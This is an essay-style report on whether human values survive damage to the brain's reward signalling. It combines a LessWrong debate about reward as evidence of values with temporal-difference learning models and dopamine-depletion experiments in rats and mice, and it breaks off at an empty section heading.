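# Do human values persist when reward signalling is damaged or absent?

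## The claim that reward is the source of human values, and how damage can test it

A reward signal marks an event as better or worse for the agent who receives it, and it can change what that agent does later. Sugar sets off such signals in a hungry person, and so does praise from a friend. Some researchers think that a person's values, meaning what the person cares about for its own sake, also rest on reward signals. If so, losing the signals should affect the values, but how it should affect them depends on what "rest on" means.

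No one can shut off every reward signal in a human brain, so the closest available tests are cases where the reward system is damaged or altered. Parkinson's disease, depression, brain injury, drugs and implanted electrodes each affect part of the system in people, and researchers disrupt it more drastically in rats and mice with toxins and genetic engineering.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the view unusually explicitly. A commenter responded with a thought experiment in which your brain loses all of its reward signals, leaving you in something like a depression, with no disgust, excitement or any other such response. You then get a controller that can program reward signals back in. With some effort, you could roughly restore your old excitement at solving a problem and your old disgust at the idea of eating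 bugs. You could also install responses you never had before. The commenter asked what you would do and what you should do. Their hunch was that life would not become pointless for a person who now wrote their own rewards, and that this is a problem for the idea that values come from the reward stream.

### Reward as evidence about values

The account begins in an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. People talk about their own values as something they can get wrong. A person who trains for years as a lawyer and then finds the work dull may say "I thought I wanted this", admitting a mistaken belief. But beliefs need evidence, and it is hard to see what could be evidence about values, since facts about how the world is do not settle how anyone should want it to be (the "is-ought gap" of the title). They answer that reward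 signals are the evidence, and that the brain treats a burst of enjoyment or disgust much as it treats any other observation, using it to update its beliefs about what it values.

Their worked example is a plate of escamoles. Someone tries the dish, enjoys it, and concludes that escamoles are good. Then they learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower their rating of the dish. Next they hear that it is very healthy. Because they already believe that health is valuable, they raise their rating, this time without any reward signal. Finally, they consider that their disgust could come from either a built-in aversion to insects in the mouth or their actual values. They know they have the aversion, so the disgust is weaker evidence about their values than it first seemed, and they undo part of the reduction.

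Statisticians call that last step "explaining away", and Lorell illustrates it in the comments with a wet pavement. Rain can wet it, and so can a sprinkler that runs at random. If each had a 30 per cent chance of happening last night, independently of the other, the chance that at least one happened is 51 per cent. Seeing a wet pavement therefore raises the chance of rain to 0.3/0.51, or about 59 per cent. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain falls back to 30 per cent, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. In the same way, a known quirk of the reward system can account for a reward signal, which then provides little evidence about the person's values.

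Wentworth and Lorell treat reward signals as evidence of a person's values, and they use an analogy to explain what those values are. They ask the reader to picture a television showing a strange object, a "squirgle", that exists only in a video made by a one-off computer program. A viewer can still discover a scratch on the squirgle, or predict that a shiny spot will still be there in a minute, because the pictures are consistent with a single object. Reward signals are the screen and values are the squirgle. A person has values to the extent that one consistent valuation gives a compact description of the many reward signals their brain receives. The person's stated preferences and choices are only rough guides to those values. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical bet. If some person's signals can't be compressed in this way, the sceptic would be right that the person's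 beliefs about values aren't about anything.

They also use the television analogy to distinguish changes in values from changes in beliefs and faults in the reward signal. If the screen shows one squirgle for an hour and a different one afterwards, the squirgle has changed. Ageing and parenthood are similar because the body delivers different rewards over a long period, so it makes sense to say that the person's values have changed. If the viewer notices a patch that was there all along, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. If half the screen goes blue, it is sensible to conclude that the television has a fault. They argue that a drug rush is like the blue screen, because everybody knows that drugs interfere with reward.

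Other commenters found the sorting less clean. One pointed out that plenty of people sincerely say they love a drug. Whether a person files the rush under "my values" or "something interfering with me" then depends on how they react to the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, and social pressure can decide that reaction. Another raised the case of rats that find salt aversive until their bodies run short of it, and then find it rewarding. It seems better to say that the rats valued a stable body chemistry throughout than that their values changed. The reply accepted this, provided that a single valuation gives the more compact description of the rewards before and after. For the medical cases, this means that a changed response to one thing need not be a changed value.

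### The database and the cache

The reply to the thought experiment, in defence of the post, argued that someone who foresaw the loss should, given their present values, arrange for their later self to be pressured to restore the old signals. The brain already does this to some extent, because most everyday planning relies on stored value, the remembered estimates of how good things are that a person learned earlier. Those estimates would remain, at least for a time, after the rewards fell to zero. Friends would probably also encourage the person to restore the signals. By contrast, a mind that had never had values or rewards, if given the same controller, would have no particular reason to choose one setting over another.

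The commenter agreed with most of this but thought it undermined the account. In the story, values now determine rewards, whereas the account needs rewards to determine values. The person would still have beliefs about what they value and would, for a while, still act on them, and together the beliefs and the behaviour would sustain the values. The commenter took this to suggest that there is more to values than the screen shows.

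The answer was an unqualified no, supported by an analogy from software. Suppose a small messaging app stores its users' messages in a database and keeps copies in a cache, which is faster but less stable. If the database is wiped and the owner refills it from the cache, engineers would still call the database the source of ground truth for messages, because one unusual event doesn't change how the system ordinarily works. Likewise, a person might refill their reward stream from stored values, and the reward stream would still be the source of their values.

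This is a good analogy, but it supports a weaker claim than the flat no. Engineers call a database the ground truth because new messages go there first, and because they trust the database if the two copies disagree. Neither fact implies that the messages stop existing when the database is empty, and in the story the owner can still refill it from the cache. By the same analogy, the values of the person with the controller outlast their reward signals for as long as the cache is intact. Anyone who gives the database reply has therefore granted the commenter's main point, and kept only a separate claim about which copy has authority when both are working.

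### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "ground truth", which is used for at least three different claims about reward and values. These claims imply different outcomes when reward signalling is damaged or absent.

- Origin: reward signals taught the person their values at some point in the past. Losing the signals in adulthood should then leave existing values alone, much as losing one's old schoolteachers does not erase arithmetic. The damage should appear in what comes next, because the person would struggle to acquire new values. Someone who lacked the signals from birth should have few values or very odd ones.
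- Maintenance: reward signals keep values in place by refreshing them. Soon after the loss the person should care about what they cared about before. Then the values should fade, and how fast they fade depends on how long stored value lasts and on how often life puts it to the test.
- Constitution: having a value consists in having certain reward signals, or a certain pattern in them (some philosophical theories of desire take roughly this form). The value should then go when the signals go, on the same day, whatever the person continues to say or do. A sincere statement of love for one's children would be a belief with nothing left for it to be about.

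Wentworth and Lorell define values as whatever best compresses the reward signals, which is a constitution claim. The database reply sounds much more like a maintenance claim, because it refers to ordinary running and to copies that last "at least for a time". The two fit together only if the signals that count are those of a whole life and not just today's, since forty years of rewards still contain a pattern after the signals stop.

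That makes the constitution claim more believable, but also much harder to test. Suppose a person's reward signals ran normally for forty years and then went flat. One compact description of that record is "the same values throughout, and broken reward signals since forty". Another is "these values until forty, and none since". The second is hardly longer than the first, so compression alone is not enough to choose between them. The examples in the post don't settle the question either. A drug rush counts as a fault because people know that drugs interfere with reward, while ageing counts as a real change because it is slow, bodily and lasting. But Parkinson's disease is also slow, bodily and lasting, and it is a textbook case of a fault. The defence of the post in the comments includes the concession that some uncertainty of this sort can never go away. By comparison, even someone who knew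 the velocity of every particle in a gas would be slightly unsure of the value of the temperature in their model, yet temperature is still a useful idea. That is reasonable, but the doubt about this person is not slight, because it is over whether their values are intact and their signals broken, or they no longer value anything.

Medical and animal evidence bears on the three claims unequally. It can count heavily against the maintenance claim, which implies that something should fade and roughly when. It can count against the origin claim through cases where the signals were missing from the start. It can count against the constitution claim only in the strict version, where today's signals are what matter, because the whole-life version is compatible with almost any result.

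### Reward signals in the brain

Reward signalling depends on more than one brain pathway, so an illness cannot remove it all by damaging just one. Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others, carries part of this signalling and affects learning, effort and movement. The neurons that release it are few and sit mostly in the midbrain, but their branches reach widely. The nigrostriatal pathway runs from the substantia nigra, in the midbrain, to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. *Dysregulation of the dopaminergic system secondary to traumatic brain injury* (2024) describes this pathway as essential for controlling movement and learning new motor skills. The mesolimbic pathway starts nearby, in the ventral tegmental area, and runs to the nucleus accumbens (the part of the striatum most involved in motivation) and the amygdala. The mesocortical pathway runs from the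 same area to the frontal cortex.

Dopamine neurons signal prediction error, among other things. This is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If a vending machine unexpectedly gives you a free coffee, the error is positive, and you learn to try the machine again. After a week of free coffee you expect it, so the error is close to zero. If the machine then gives nothing, the error is negative. *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* (2026) summarises research in which dopamine responses follow this pattern, first tracking the unexpected reward and later shifting to the cue that predicts it. Learning theory uses the error in a formula for updating stored value.

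Berridge's experiments on taste led him and Robinson to abandon the idea, long held by scientists and the public, that dopamine is pleasure. They recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) that they believed it themselves in the 1980s. Human babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can use these reactions to measure pleasure in animals that cannot describe it. If dopamine were pleasure, drugs that block it should have reduced the lip-licking, but they made no difference. Berridge and colleagues then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when sugar solution reached their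 mouths.

Researchers distinguish between liking a reward and wanting it. Liking is the pleasure reaction to a reward when it arrives. Wanting, in Berridge and Robinson's sense, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and effort. Dopamine matters a great deal for wanting and apparently very little for liking. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they like them, and patients with Parkinson's disease give normal pleasure ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. Liking seems to depend more on opioids, morphine-like chemicals that the brain makes. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre, including one in the nucleus accumbens, where a drug microinjection can double the number of pleased faces a rat makes at a sweet taste.

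Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist with a rival theory, doubts that the two are so separate. In his theory, presented in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), genes or learning specify something as a goal, and that one specification produces both the effort to get it and the emotion felt on getting it. Evolving one specification for both would be efficient. Rolls may well be right about how the goal gets specified. But one specification can feed two mechanisms, and damage can break one and spare the other, as appears to have happened in the rats.

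The third item on Berridge's list, ordinary wanting, may be the most important for the question of values. This is the kind of wanting involved in wanting to learn Italian, and it requires an explicit idea of the thing and some notion of how to get it. Berridge links it to parts of the cortex, including the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes, whereas cue-driven wanting depends heavily on dopamine below the cortex. The two can conflict, as when a person feels a strong urge for something they do not want at all in the ordinary sense. So a person who has lost cue-driven wanting may still have the ordinary kind, though perhaps with much less power to make them act.

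### What counts as a value, and how to tell whether it persists

In this report, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake and endorses on reflection. An urge is a passing desire that a person may disown even while giving in to it. A goal is something a person is trying to bring about, often for the sake of something else, as when a father saves money for his daughter's education. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers, and it can continue after it no longer serves a purpose. Someone who drives to their old office out of habit need not value being there. Damage to reward signalling could destroy any one of these and leave the others intact, so evidence of reduced "motivation" does not by itself show whether values have changed.

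Five measures help to keep the findings apart.

- Pleasure reactions: facial responses to a taste, or a person's rating of how much they enjoyed something that has just arrived.
- Choice between options: which of two things the animal or person picks when neither costs much more than the other.
- Effort: how much work, waiting or discomfort they will accept to get it.
- New learning: whether their behaviour adjusts when something turns out better or worse than it used to be.
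- Avowed care: what a person says matters to them, including what they regret losing and whether they want it back.

The last measure is available only for people, and it comes closest to values as defined here. It also gives the thought experiment a real counterpart. A patient who has stopped enjoying music, and who seeks treatment because they want to love it again, is in effect trying to return the controller to its old settings.

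The measures do give different results. The rats without dopamine scored normally on pleasure reactions but zero on effort. Robinson and Berridge report that these rats could still do some new learning. After training that made the sweet taste aversive, they gaped at it in disgust. In an experiment described in the same review, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either, called both worthless, and often insisted that they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. From the button data alone, an observer would have inferred a preference that the users sincerely denied.

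### Limits of the evidence

Losing dopamine does not remove all reward, partly because the opioid hotspots also contribute to it. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* (2026) describes how researchers have dropped the idea of dopamine as one unified reward signal. Some dopamine neurons fire more at cues for good things, some fire less during bad events, and others respond to whatever matters to the animal, good or bad. Even if values survive the loss of dopamine, that does not show they would survive the thought experiment, which also removes disgust and excitement.

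Real damage is also seldom total, and it may affect some reward signals more than others. *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors* (2026) reports that in depression the brain responds weakly when things go better than expected, while its response to things going worse often stays normal or even grows. A person who receives only the negative signals is steadily misinformed about their values, rather than uninformed as they would be with no signals at all, and might end up caring less for that reason. If values fade in depression, the remaining signals could therefore be the cause.

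Dopamine supports attention, working memory and decision-making as well as reward (*Dopamine and Acetylcholine in the Striatum*, 2026), so damage that disrupts reward signalling can impair these abilities too. A patient who drops a lifelong project may have stopped caring about it, or may no longer be able to keep its steps in mind.

The hardest step is inferring what someone cares about from what they do. The rats that would have starved beside their food still enjoyed sugar, so their failure to eat was not indifference to the taste. A person with the same kind of damage might lie still all day while caring as much as ever about the people in the next room. A person can also keep going to church or phoning their sister out of habit after they have stopped caring, or repeat from memory a statement of values they no longer hold. Speech is better evidence when it includes detail, such as regret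 over a particular loss, or when the speaker stands to lose something, as when asking for a risky treatment. Animals cannot give this evidence. Experiments on rats and mice can show in fine detail what happens to pleasure, choice, effort and learning, but they leave open whether the animals had anything like values to lose.

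## What learning theory predicts when reward is lost

A person can lose reward in more than one way. A pastry may stop tasting pleasant. It may still taste pleasant, but the brain no longer updates its memory of how good pastries are. Or the memory may be intact but no longer motivate the person to get up and get one. Learning theory distinguishes these faults and makes a different prediction for each.

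Its most influential version is temporal-difference learning. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), psychologists first showed that animals learn when their predictions fail. These experiments inspired mathematical models and then machine-learning algorithms, and neuroscientists later found that midbrain dopamine neurons behave much like the error term in one of those algorithms.

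### The temporal-difference update

The rule for changing a stored value is short:

new V = V + α × error, where error = r + next V − V

V is the stored value of the present situation, meaning how much reward to expect from here on. The reward that arrives now is r, and "next V" is the stored value of the next situation. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of the error each update corrects. The full version also multiplies next V by a discount factor, γ, so that later rewards count for less, but the examples here keep γ at 1.

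Suppose a café's pastry delivers a reward of 10 and a regular customer has learned to expect that. Nothing relevant follows the pastry, so next V is 0. The error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, so V stays at 10.

The "next V" term allows learning without an immediate reward. When the customer first notices that a street leads to the café, r is 0, the street's V is 0 and next V is 10. The error is 10, so with α at 0.1 the street's value rises to 1 before the customer eats. By repeating this step, the rule can pass value back from a reward to events long before it.

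### Zero reward, a weak error signal and no updating

Suppose that an illness makes every pastry register as zero reward while the rest of the system works. On the first visit the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, so V falls to 9, and on the second it falls to 8.1. After 10 visits V is about 3.5, and after 20 it is about 1.2. This is ordinary extinction, and the arithmetic is the same whether the pastry got worse or the customer's reward signal broke.

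The café's value falls only when the customer visits, so someone who fell ill and never went back would keep the old value of 10 for as long as the memory lasted. Things further from the reward also lose their value later. If the street began at 10 too, and the customer walks down it on every visit, its value is still about 7.4 after 10 visits and 3.9 after 20, because it can fall only after the café's value has fallen. The maintenance claim, that reward signals keep values in place by refreshing them, therefore predicts a specific order of loss rather than a general decline. The pleasures a person keeps going back to should fade first, and the things they care about that are several steps removed from any pleasure should fade last.

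If the reward arrives normally but the error signal shrinks to 5 per cent of its usual strength, the old value doesn't change. The customer expects 10 and receives 10, so there is no error to shrink. The weak signal does slow the learning of new values. Suppose a new café opens whose pastries are also worth 10. A healthy customer's V for it would climb from 0 to about 8.8 in 20 visits. With the weak signal, V would reach only about 0.95 in that time, and would need some 420 visits to reach 8.8. The weak signal also slows the extinction of old values. If the first café's pastries became worthless, V would still be about 9 after 20 visits. This pattern fits the origin claim, which holds that reward taught people their values but that they no longer need it to keep them.

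If updating stops completely, old values stay as they were, including any that have become out of date, and no new ones form. The thought experiment about a brain that loses every reward signal therefore depends on whether the error signal is lost too. If the brain registers zero reward but keeps learning, its stored values fade, but they stay fixed if it also loses the error signal. On this theory, a complete loss could preserve a person's stored values better than a partial one.

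Damage that affects positive and negative errors unequally gives a fourth result. Suppose a café's pastry is worth 20 on half of all days and nothing on the other half, so that V hovers around 10. If an illness halves the positive errors but leaves the negative ones unchanged, V drifts down until the two balance, at about 6.7. The customer's learned value for the pastries has then fallen by a third, even though the pastries and the experience of eating them are as good on average as before.

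### Does dopamine carry the error?

These forecasts apply to dopamine loss only if dopamine is the error signal, and neuroscientists still argue about that.

Some of the best recent evidence for the error formula comes from mice. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) engineered dopamine neurons to respond to light. In place of a natural reward, they delivered a flash to the neurons' branches in the nucleus accumbens after one smell but not after another. They set the flash to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water does. Over training, the smell paired with the flash came to trigger dopamine, the response to an expected flash shrank, and a missing flash produced a dip in dopamine, as the formula predicts. The learned responses were small, about 5 per cent of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

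The researchers then tested the formula by silencing part of the accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water. If neurons there supply V, silencing them should leave an error close to r alone, so expected water should produce a dopamine response like that to a surprise. The response to expected water did rise sharply, while the response to unexpected water did not.

Campbell and colleagues also estimated the circuit's discount factor. A reward one second away counted for about 53 per cent of an immediate one, although another group's estimate was nearer 90 per cent. At 53 per cent per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than a fifth of 1 per cent of an immediate one. At 90 per cent, the value falls that low within about a minute. Both estimates come from mice, and the time horizon may differ elsewhere in the brain. But it is hard to see how a circuit that discounts this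 steeply could by itself keep a father saving for his daughter's education.

In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved in the work, pointed out that the team had measured facial movements after the smells but had not shown that stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices. A different experiment, reported in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), partly fills that gap. Mice turned a wheel left or right, and their only reward was a one-second burst of stimulation to their dopamine neurons. One direction made the stimulation available 70 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. When the experimenters swapped the directions without warning, the mice adjusted.

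That result alone does not show that dopamine is the prediction error, since the burst could equally have acted as a reward, r. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) is a commentary on an experiment that separates the two possibilities. It concludes that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, not simply by changing how good the reward seems.

The main rival theory of learning is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which dopamine marks whether a meaningful event, such as a reward, has a causal link to something that happened shortly before. Its proposer, Vijay Namboodiri, told Mesa that the light experiments do not entirely rule it out. Qian, Hennig, Matias and colleagues (2025) had already tested it by giving mice extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine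 response to it fell. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. A theory that only compares how often reward comes with and without the original cue should predict the same result in both cases. Qian and colleagues found that temporal-difference models could explain the difference and that ANCCR could not. A commentary, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted this as reaffirming the prediction-error account.

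Two findings challenge the prediction-error account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart. A backward-looking theory predicts this, but a fixed learning rate (α) does not. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, the dopamine response to the cue grew steadily over some 800 trials. An error signal should shrink once the reward is no longer a surprise, but the response to the reward did not shrink significantly. The paper proposes that dopamine sets how fast the animal learns.

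This last disagreement makes little difference to the predicted effects of damage. The formula multiplies the learning rate by the error, so cutting either one to 5 per cent gives the same numbers: the old café's value stays at 10 and the new one's reaches 0.95. ANCCR also implies that an animal without dopamine would struggle to learn which events lead to reward. All of these theories predict trouble with new learning, but none implies that losing dopamine immediately erases old learning.

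A more radical alternative is that dopamine changes performance and not learning. A mouse's movements change as it learns a task, so a signal that drove movement would also change over training and could be mistaken for a teaching signal. Campbell and colleagues provide partial evidence against this, because dopamine neurons in their study developed the new responses even in mice whose movements did not detectably change. In the reward-spacing experiment, mice that received a reward on only half the trials licked at the cue less than half as fast as mice that always received one (1.65 against 4.5 licks per second), but the two groups had almost the same dopamine response to the cue. If dopamine simply drove licking, the group that licked more slowly should have had a smaller response.

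Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that dopamine both supports learning and drives responding. They note that the temporal-difference algorithm specifies how an animal learns to predict reward, but not what makes it respond. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) reports that dopamine in monkeys tracks both prediction errors and how well the animal is performing. Dopamine signals also may not be specific to reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports error-like responses while animals learned that one neutral cue follows another. Losing dopamine could then impair an animal's knowledge of the world as well as its sense of what things are worth.

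The learning and performance accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for an animal that trains without dopamine and then gets it back. If dopamine is needed for learning, the animal has to learn the task from the beginning. If dopamine is needed only for performance, the animal should do well on the first try, because it already learned what to do during training. Researchers have run versions of this test on animals that cannot make or use dopamine.

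### Dopamine as a gain on what the animal has learned

Collins and Frank (2014), in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, built a model in which dopamine affects both learning and performance. Each action has two stored numbers. G, for "Go", rises when the action turns out better than expected, and N, for "NoGo", rises when it turns out worse. Roughly, G records the benefits and N the costs. They correspond to two populations of neurons in the striatum, one of which dopamine excites and the other of which it quietens. When the animal chooses, the model combines the two numbers:

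choice strength = βG × G − βN × N

The dopamine level at the moment of choice sets the β terms, which are weights on an action's benefits and drawbacks. High dopamine raises the weight on benefits and lowers the weight on drawbacks, and low dopamine does the reverse.

A hard option, perhaps cooking a favourite meal, might have G at 9 and N at 5, and an easy one, such as eating crackers, might have G at 4 and N at 1. With both gains, βG and βN, at 1, the meal scores 9 − 5 = 4 and the crackers score 4 − 1 = 3. If dopamine drops so that βG is 0.5 and βN is 1.5, the meal scores 4.5 − 7.5 = −3 and the crackers score 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Under the model's rule for turning scores into probabilities, the chance of cooking falls from about 73 per cent to about 3 per cent. What the person has learned hasn't changed, and G for the meal is still 9, more than double G for the crackers.

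A deeper drop in dopamine could stop action entirely. With βG at 0.25 and βN at 1.75, even the crackers score −0.75. If doing nothing scores zero, the person does nothing, even though every stored benefit is intact. This would fit the rats that stopped eating after losing nearly all their dopamine.

The made-up numbers follow the same logic as a simulation that Collins and Frank compared with real rats in a maze. One arm held four food pellets behind a barrier, and the other held two pellets with no barrier. Healthy rats climbed for the four pellets. Rats with depleted dopamine usually settled for two, but they climbed for the four when the other arm was empty. So they could still climb, and they still wanted food enough to do it when there was no easier way to get any. The model reproduced this pattern when it learned with normal dopamine and only its gains were changed afterwards. Anyone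 inferring the rats' preferences from their choices would have concluded, wrongly on this account, that four pellets had lost their appeal.

Restoring dopamine should restore the old behaviour immediately if low gain is the only problem, but the model also predicts that a long period of low gain can do lasting harm. Collins and Frank simulated an experiment in which rodents tried to stay on a rotating rod while a drug blocked their dopamine receptors. The drug made the animals slow, so they kept falling and wrongly learned that even the right movements did not lead to reward. After the drug wore off, they learned the task more slowly than animals that had never tried it. Similarly, a patient who keeps attempting something they love, but does it badly because of the illness, could gradually learn to avoid it.

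Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, note that G and N in the original model both shrink to zero after very long training, even in a healthy agent. This happens because each update is proportional to the current number. A 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the original (1.1 × 0.9), so ordinary fluctuation gradually shrinks both numbers. Their revised version keeps the numbers stable by rescaling the error and slowing learning as the agent becomes more certain. Fading in the original model is therefore weak evidence that values would fade in a brain.

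### Value worked out on the spot

In the accounts so far, the animal looks up a stored value for a thing, and perhaps raises or lowers it. It might instead remember only what the thing is like, and work out how good that is from its current bodily state.

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested this on 12 rats. (Mike Robinson is not the Robinson who wrote the addiction review with Berridge.) A metal lever slid into the cage with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A different lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by neither. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

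After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state these animals had never been in. The next day they presented the lever without any salt. The rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting, but the first time the lever appeared that day, they went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Most also licked their lips at the lever, as rats do at a pleasant taste.

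A stored value can't explain this. If V for the salt lever was −2 the evening before, it was still −2 in the morning, because the rats had received no new reward. Under the temporal-difference rule, V would rise only over several trials in which the rats tasted the salt and found it good. A general rise in gain also fits poorly, because the rats' interest in the sugar lever did not increase. That interest may have had little room to rise, since the sugar lever was already very attractive, but the change was specific to what the body lacked.

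Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In the simplest case, with nothing further to predict, the formula adds the natural logarithm of a bodily factor, κ, to the learned value. In the state where the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lever keeps its value of −2. If the shortage raised κ to about 148, the logarithm would be 5 and the lever would be worth +3. Addition can make a negative value positive, whereas multiplying −2 by any positive gain would only make the lever more or less repulsive. When the rats' salt levels had recovered a few days later, the lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had retasted the strong solution.

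How far this result extends is uncertain. In earlier experiments on learned actions, rats that became short of salt often didn't work for it until they had tasted it while deficient. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their rats behaved differently because the experiment used a distinctive cue. Salt hunger is also an inherited need with its own hormones, and the experiment doesn't show that a person's love of music or of their children motivates them in the same way.

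This mechanism may not depend on dopamine. Neurons in the dopamine-producing region became much more active when salt-hungry rats encountered the lever, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite, though it did affect how much water the animals drank. Some of these on-the-spot valuations might therefore still work if the nucleus accumbens lost dopamine.

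If any human values work like this, they come closest to the constitution claim, because their force depends on current signals. They would disappear as soon as those signals were lost. They would also return as soon as the signals did, without relearning, because the person would still know what the valued thing was like.

### Predictions compared

Real damage can combine several of these faults, and an animal may use stored and recomputed values together. The table takes each fault alone.

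| What fails | Old preferences | New learning | Effort | Recovery when the signal returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward reads as zero, but updating works | Fade each time the person tries the thing; untried ones last | The person learns that new things are worth nothing | Falls as stored values fall | Gradual, and only if the person tries again; V climbs from 1.2 to about 8.9 in 20 good trials |
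| Error signal falls to 5% of normal | Stay, and resist extinction | About 20 times slower | Normal for old rewards, low for new ones | Old values need no repair; new learning resumes at normal speed |
| Updating stops | Stay, even when out of date | None | Unchanged for old rewards | Learning resumes from where it stopped |
| Low dopamine turns down benefits and turns up costs | Stay in memory, but choices shift to easy options | Possible, though repeated failure can teach avoidance | Falls sharply | Immediate after a short loss; slow if failure has taught avoidance |
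| Signals for working out value on the spot disappear | Vanish or change at once | The person can still learn what things are like and what predicts them | Falls at once for whatever depended on those signals | Immediate, at the first encounter |

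## Animals that cannot make or use dopamine

In 1978 Roy Wise and colleagues gave rats pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, after the rats had learned to press a lever for food. The rats could still press the lever and did so at first, but they slowly gave up even though the food kept coming, much as undrugged rats do when the food stops. Wise took this to mean that food no longer rewarded them. From such results he developed the "anhedonia hypothesis", which holds that dopamine is responsible for the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and for the pleasure animals learn to take in cues for them. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, call it perhaps the most influential interpretation of dopamine's role in reward.

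Learning theory predicts a slow decline in pressing when every reward is registered as zero but updating continues. If pimozide had only weakened the error signal, the rats should have kept pressing.

John Salamone and others objected that the drug might have reduced the rats' willingness to make an effort without changing how much they valued food. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012), a review, describes experiments by Salamone in which changing an animal's dopamine did not change which food it preferred when both were freely available, but did change how hard it would work for the preferred food. On this view, the rats on pimozide still valued the food, but not enough to keep pressing the lever for it. The timing counts somewhat against this objection, since a greater aversion to effort should have discouraged the rats from the first press. A defender could reply that pressing takes more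 effort as a rat tires. Lever presses can't settle the matter, because a rat would stop pressing whether it found the food worthless or the pressing exhausting.

### Taste without work

Berridge and Robinson tested the dopamine-depleted rats described earlier, which enjoyed sugar but never sought it. They delivered sugar water or bitter quinine through a thin tube in each rat's mouth, so the rat did not have to seek or choose anything. They counted tongue movements and gapes in slow-motion video.

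The researchers destroyed the dopamine by injecting a toxin where the fibres of the nigrostriatal and mesolimbic pathways run close together. Of the 28 rats injected, they report results only for the 12 that refused all food throughout the taste tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. They kept these rats alive by stomach tube. Dopamine loss varied more among the 12 than the usual summary of the experiment suggests. On average, they had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98 per cent in the dorsal striatum, but only three had lost about 99 per cent in both regions.

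The 12 rats made as many pleasure reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and the number rose when the solution was stronger. Their reactions to quinine were also normal. The three worst-affected rats showed the same pattern, but three animals are too few to support a strong claim.

These reactions could be reflexes, since rats still make them after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the forebrain. Losing dopamine might therefore have removed pleasure from the forebrain without changing the rats' facial reactions. Berridge and Robinson tested this by teaching the rats a new dislike, which rats with a disconnected forebrain cannot learn. They gave eight of the dopamine-depleted rats a pleasant new taste and then injected lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, the depleted rats gaped at the taste as much as healthy rats with the same training. One of the three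 worst-affected rats also continued to make pleasure reactions, but all three gaped more than before. The depleted rats could evidently still use their forebrains to evaluate tastes and revise those evaluations.

Pimozide had seemed to be an exception. Some experiments suggested that it gradually turned rats against a sweet taste that lasted several minutes, which would have matched the gradual decline in lever pressing. Laboratories on both sides of the dispute re-examined the effect together and could not reproduce the crucial evidence. By then, Wise had withdrawn the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

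Wise continued to claim that dopamine is necessary for learning about rewards. Wise and Jordan (2021), in *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction*, argue that animals without dopamine have only unlearned reflexes. Such an animal swallows food put in its mouth and pulls away from pain, but it never learns to search for food or avoid pain. The depleted rats did learn to dislike a taste that preceded sickness, which is limited evidence against this view. That kind of learning may be a special case, and it does not show that an animal without dopamine can learn where to find something good.

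### Mice that cannot make dopamine

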